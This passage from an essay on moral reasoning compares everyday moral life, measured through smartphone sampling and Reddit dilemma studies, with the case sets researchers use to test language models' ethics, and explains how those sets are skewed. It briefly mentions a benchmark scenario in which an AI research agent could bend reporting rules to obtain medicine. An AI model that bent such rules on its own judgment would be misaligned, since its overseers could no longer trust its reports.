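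So the first argument against far-fetched cases applies to machines too, and gives us a reason to distrust their verdicts on such cases. But it also gives us a reason to test them on such cases, since an agent that will meet strange situations will have to act in them. The argument that principles are only for circumstances like ours doesn't help the agent decide what to do. Suppose an agent promises a user that it will keep a secret, and its operator then makes a thousand copies of it. Whether each copy is bound by the promise is a far-fetched question for Ines, who will never be copied, but an agent might have to answer it in its ordinary work.

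## How much of everyday moral life the case sets cover

People are much more likely to wonder whether they can skip a cousin's wedding or ask a flatmate to pay more rent than to have to decide what a thousand copies of an AI agent owe to one user. To find out whether the cases researchers put to language models are a good sample of everyday moral questions, we first need to know which moral questions people ordinarily face.

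### Moral events at random moments

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used smartphones to sample people's moral experiences, much as Brunswik's experimenter had sampled a student's day. They signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Participants reported whether they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described what had happened.

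Participants sent in 13,240 reports, of which 28.9% mentioned a moral or immoral event. At that rate, three or four hours of a twelve-hour day would contain one. About half the events (50.6%) concerned care or harm, 13.9% fairness and 12.8% honesty. Authority, sanctity, loyalty, self-discipline and liberty each accounted for 3% to 6%.

This is good evidence of how often people notice something moral, but many of these events would make poor tests of a principle. Someone who carries a neighbour's shopping upstairs has done a good thing without facing a hard choice. People may also be selective about what they report. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news report on the study, they were about three times as likely to report a moral act of their own as an immoral one. Even 13,240 reports would contain few rare, high-stakes cases.

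### What people ask strangers to judge

The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" is closer to a collection of dilemmas, because people post there when they aren't sure whether they behaved badly. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. They drew up a catalogue of 29 types of dilemma, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a program on those labels to classify the rest. One post can belong to several types. These are some of the commonest, along with broken promises:

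| What the person may have done wrong | Share of posts |
|---|---:|
| Did something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Overreacted to someone's behaviour | 35.7% |
| Didn't do something that the other person in a relationship expected | 24.0% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Was rude | 21.2% |
| Told a hurtful truth | 14.3% |
| Broke a promise | 9.0% |

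That 9% is about 33,000 broken promises, more than Ines could judge in a year of full-time work. The case of the mugger's victim probably isn't among them, because he would have little reason to ask strangers whether he was right to keep his £50.

The forum's most common dilemmas are mostly between people who know each other, while trolley dilemmas are usually about strangers. Disappointing someone's expectations comes up more often between people who are close, and reporting someone to the authorities more often between people who aren't. A set of cases about strangers will therefore contain too few of the dilemmas that people most often bring to the forum.

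Yudkin and colleagues checked whether the forum was typical by asking 510 people, chosen to match the US population, to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in the two samples correlated at 0.73, so one sample accounts for only about half the variation in the other. Accidental harm was the most common type in the new sample. The catalogue of types therefore seems to apply well outside the forum, but the forum's percentages are only a rough guide to how often each type occurs.

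The two studies differ on how well the five headings of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, fit everyday life. Hofmann and colleagues could place 80.1% of their events under one of them. On the forum, several types of dilemma, including violating someone's privacy, revealing a secret and failing to do what someone expects, had almost no correlation with any of the foundations. The methods may explain much of the difference. Hofmann's team assigned events to headings, and care is a broad one, whereas Yudkin's team used a dictionary of words associated with each foundation. But anyone who generates cases from the five headings, as Kilov and colleagues did for their sensitivity test, could cover all five and still include no cases about revealing a secret.

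### What researchers give to language models

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, and only 14 used real-world cases, with some papers using more than one kind. The survey counts papers, which vary enormously in how many cases they use. Its search ended in July 2025, so newer work may have changed the proportions.

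The sets in the survey range from eight medical cases to over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, the latter by Jin and colleagues. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a digest of research from Lazar's group, reports that Jin's team tested models in 107 languages, or about 900 variants per language if they were spread evenly. Translations can show whether a model's verdict depends on the language, but they don't add new kinds of situation.

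The digest describes two more projects from 2025 in the same tradition. One tested 52 models on driving dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, and the other, MoralLens, tested more than 50 models on 640 trolley variants. More capable models appealed more to consequences when the two groups of people at risk differed in size, and more to duties when the groups were equal. A narrow set of cases works well for this kind of comparison, but it can't show how the models reason about everyday matters such as rent.

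Earlier projects tried to cover ordinary morality more broadly. The ETHICS dataset, from around 2020, compared models' answers with the judgments of paid online workers. The Commonsense Norm Bank of 2021 combined five datasets into a collection of millions of moral judgments by Americans. Researchers used it to train Delphi, a program that judged any act a user typed in. Raters accepted 92.1% of its answers, according to the science magazine Nautilus. But Delphi also called a fecal transplant, an effective medical treatment, "disgusting", which is true in a way but doesn't help anyone decide whether to have one. Its creators acknowledged that the data mainly reflected English-speaking American culture.

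More recent sets contain fuller stories. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, all from the same Reddit forum. Models came close to the human verdicts when people largely agreed, but their predictions were seriously weak on the most divisive dilemmas. There, even the best combination of models differed from people by about 30 percentage points in the share of answers calling the behaviour acceptable.

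*MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 scenarios. In 58.6% of them an AI model advises a person, and in the rest it acts by itself. The everyday advice scenarios come from an earlier set called DailyDilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked you an unappealing meal to show they care, and you wonder whether to force yourself to eat it. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios, at least 20 for each, and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Almost 39% of the criteria are about identifying relevant considerations and assumptions, so Ines could use those to look for features missing from her own list.

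| Set | Size | Who wrote the cases | Realism | What is missing |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Jin's trolley set | Over 97,000 | Researchers, by varying the trolley problem | Low | Nearly everything except sacrifice |
| MoralLens | 640 | Researchers, by varying the trolley problem | Low | Nearly everything except sacrifice |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Millions of judgments | Contributors to five earlier datasets | Everyday acts | Most cultures outside the United States |
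| Yudkin's forum posts | 369,161 | People involved in the disputes | High | Obvious wrongs and the other side's account |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 1,618 | Forum users, with rewriting by GPT-4o-mini | Fairly high | Posts that still looked as if they came from the forum |
| *MoReBench* | 1,000 | Experts and earlier researchers, with additions by language models | Mixed | Discrimination, and any third option |

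### How the realistic sets are skewed

People post on the forum about quarrels and doubts, so they are unlikely to ask whether they should repay a loan they obviously owe, or whether it was wrong to stab someone. Yudkin and colleagues note that the forum probably excludes the most serious harms, which affects comparisons between types of wrong. On average, 45.3% of votes went against the writer in posts about cheating, compared with 39.2% in posts about intentional harm. We can't conclude that people think cheating is worse, because the worst intentional harms were probably never put to a vote.

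The posts also give only one side of the story, and in 89% of them the writer is the person whose behaviour is in question. 44% of Reddit users are between 18 and 29, an age when people are more likely to argue with flatmates than to choose a nursing home for a parent.

Russo and colleagues introduced another bias when they tried to prevent language models, which might have memorised the forum's verdicts from Reddit, from repeating them instead of judging the posts. They had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's language and structure, then asked it three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% for which it never said yes. This makes memorised answers less likely, but the remaining dilemmas may be unlike the average post. Also, the human judgments came from people who had read the originals, so if a retelling left out the detail that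 decided their verdict, the people and the models were judging different cases.

Cases written by a model tend to contain whatever the prompt requested. *MoReBench* used models to add factors to scenarios to make them harder to decide, so the set can't show what share of everyday decisions are hard. Many of its scenarios about AI agents come from a collection designed around the dangers of misbehaving AI, including one in which a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. *MoReBench* also removed scenarios containing discrimination or bias. There were good reasons for this, but it means a principle could do well on the whole set without being tested on a case about a landlord who turns away black tenants.

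Reweighting could bring the proportions closer to those in Yudkin's representative sample, but it could not restore the landlord.

### Noticing that there is a question

Even when a written case is realistic, the reader can tell from it that there is a moral question to answer. Suppose Ines asks an AI assistant to plan her June, and it reads 4,000 of her messages. In one, from last autumn, she told a friend, "Of course I'll be there when you come home from hospital." According to another, the operation is now on 10 June. The assistant finds a cheap flight to Lisbon on the 11th. Nobody has asked it a moral question, and neither message contains the word "promise". A test case based on this would begin "Ines promised a friend" and end with the question of whether she may go.

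Snoswell and colleagues compare this kind of preparation to doing "99% of the work" for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but the scenarios are heavily condensed. Those in *MoReBench* average 195 words, and the longest has 393. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out what mattered, and only five used anything other than text. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to test models on the records that working AI agents produce, without first cutting them down to the moment when something morally important happens.

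A judge can test a principle on cases that other people have found. But unless a machine can recognise a moral question in a pile of messages, it can test Ines's principle only on the kinds of promise that somebody has already identified. With that ability, it could read a million such records and find kinds that she and Priya would never have imagined.

The studies of people have a similar gap. Hofmann's participants could report only events that struck them as moral, and people post on the forum only about behaviour that has bothered them or somebody else. A manager who has never wondered whether it is fair to give all the late shifts to the one employee without children would not report the practice in either study.

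### Duties with a history

Suppose a man refuses to drive his brother to the airport. By itself, the refusal seems trivial. It seems mean if the brother has spent three years driving him to hospital twice a week, but fair enough if the man has already given his brother forty lifts this year. Neither brother promised anything, so a principle about promises won't explain the difference.

A writer can describe the three years of hospital visits in a sentence, but only after deciding that they are what matters in the brothers' history. Someone living through the situation has to work that out, and may remember his own favours better than his brother's. Relationships feature prominently on the forum, which suggests that this difficulty is common.

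Earlier events also influence what people do next. In Hofmann's study, people who had benefited from a good deed were more likely than average to do one later that day, while those who had done a good deed were more likely to do something immoral afterwards. These patterns in behaviour show that moral events in real life are connected, but not that anyone's duties changed.

In 66 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, the cases were fixed in advance, and a model's choices affected what it faced next in only two. Researchers could give models a long history of a case instead of a summary, although long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

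### Options that the writer left out

Ines asked only whether a man who promised to put flowers on a grave every spring may stop. She never considered that he could have paid a gardener to do it. Her principle covers when someone may break a promise, but not whether paying a substitute counts as keeping it. She could judge a million cases in which the only options were "continue" and "stop" without discovering this gap.

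Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when a dilemma has more than two options. They used 307 dilemmas, roughly half adapted from film plots and half about AI agents, and added two options to each. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a person the original story ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the majority vote.

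People chose one of the two added options in about 60% of the dilemmas. That is not far above the 50% expected from random choices among the four options. The instructions also emphasised feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have favoured compromise. Still, a test with only the two original options would have recorded a verdict for one side or the other in those dilemmas, even though people preferred neither.

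Choi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In 2022, Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war that included intermediate options, and 71% of them chose a compromise at least once. In 2013, Di Nucci found that people became much less willing to divert the trolley once they also had the option of sacrificing themselves. Someone who approves of diverting it in the usual version may therefore mean only that this is better than letting five people die.

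Philosophers often limit a case to two options on purpose. If the bystander in Switch could shout a warning, everyone would tell him to shout, and we would learn nothing about double effect. Two options are enough to compare principles that conflict over them. But if we want a principle to guide people in daily life, we need to know what it implies when they can also phone, apologise, pay someone or ask for another week.

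Language models could supply many of the missing options. Evaluators preferred compromises written by three models overall to those written by people with postgraduate training. GPT-5's compromises scored best for balancing the two sides but lowest of the three models for feasibility.

Letting models judge the options as well may be a mistake. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. For the human participants, the figures were 60% and 62%. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain some of the gap, but then we would expect the people's choices to differ more too. The models may prefer the way GPT-5 writes. If so, when a machine invented a third option for Ines and then approved of it, its approval would reflect how the option was written rather than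 whether it was a good one.
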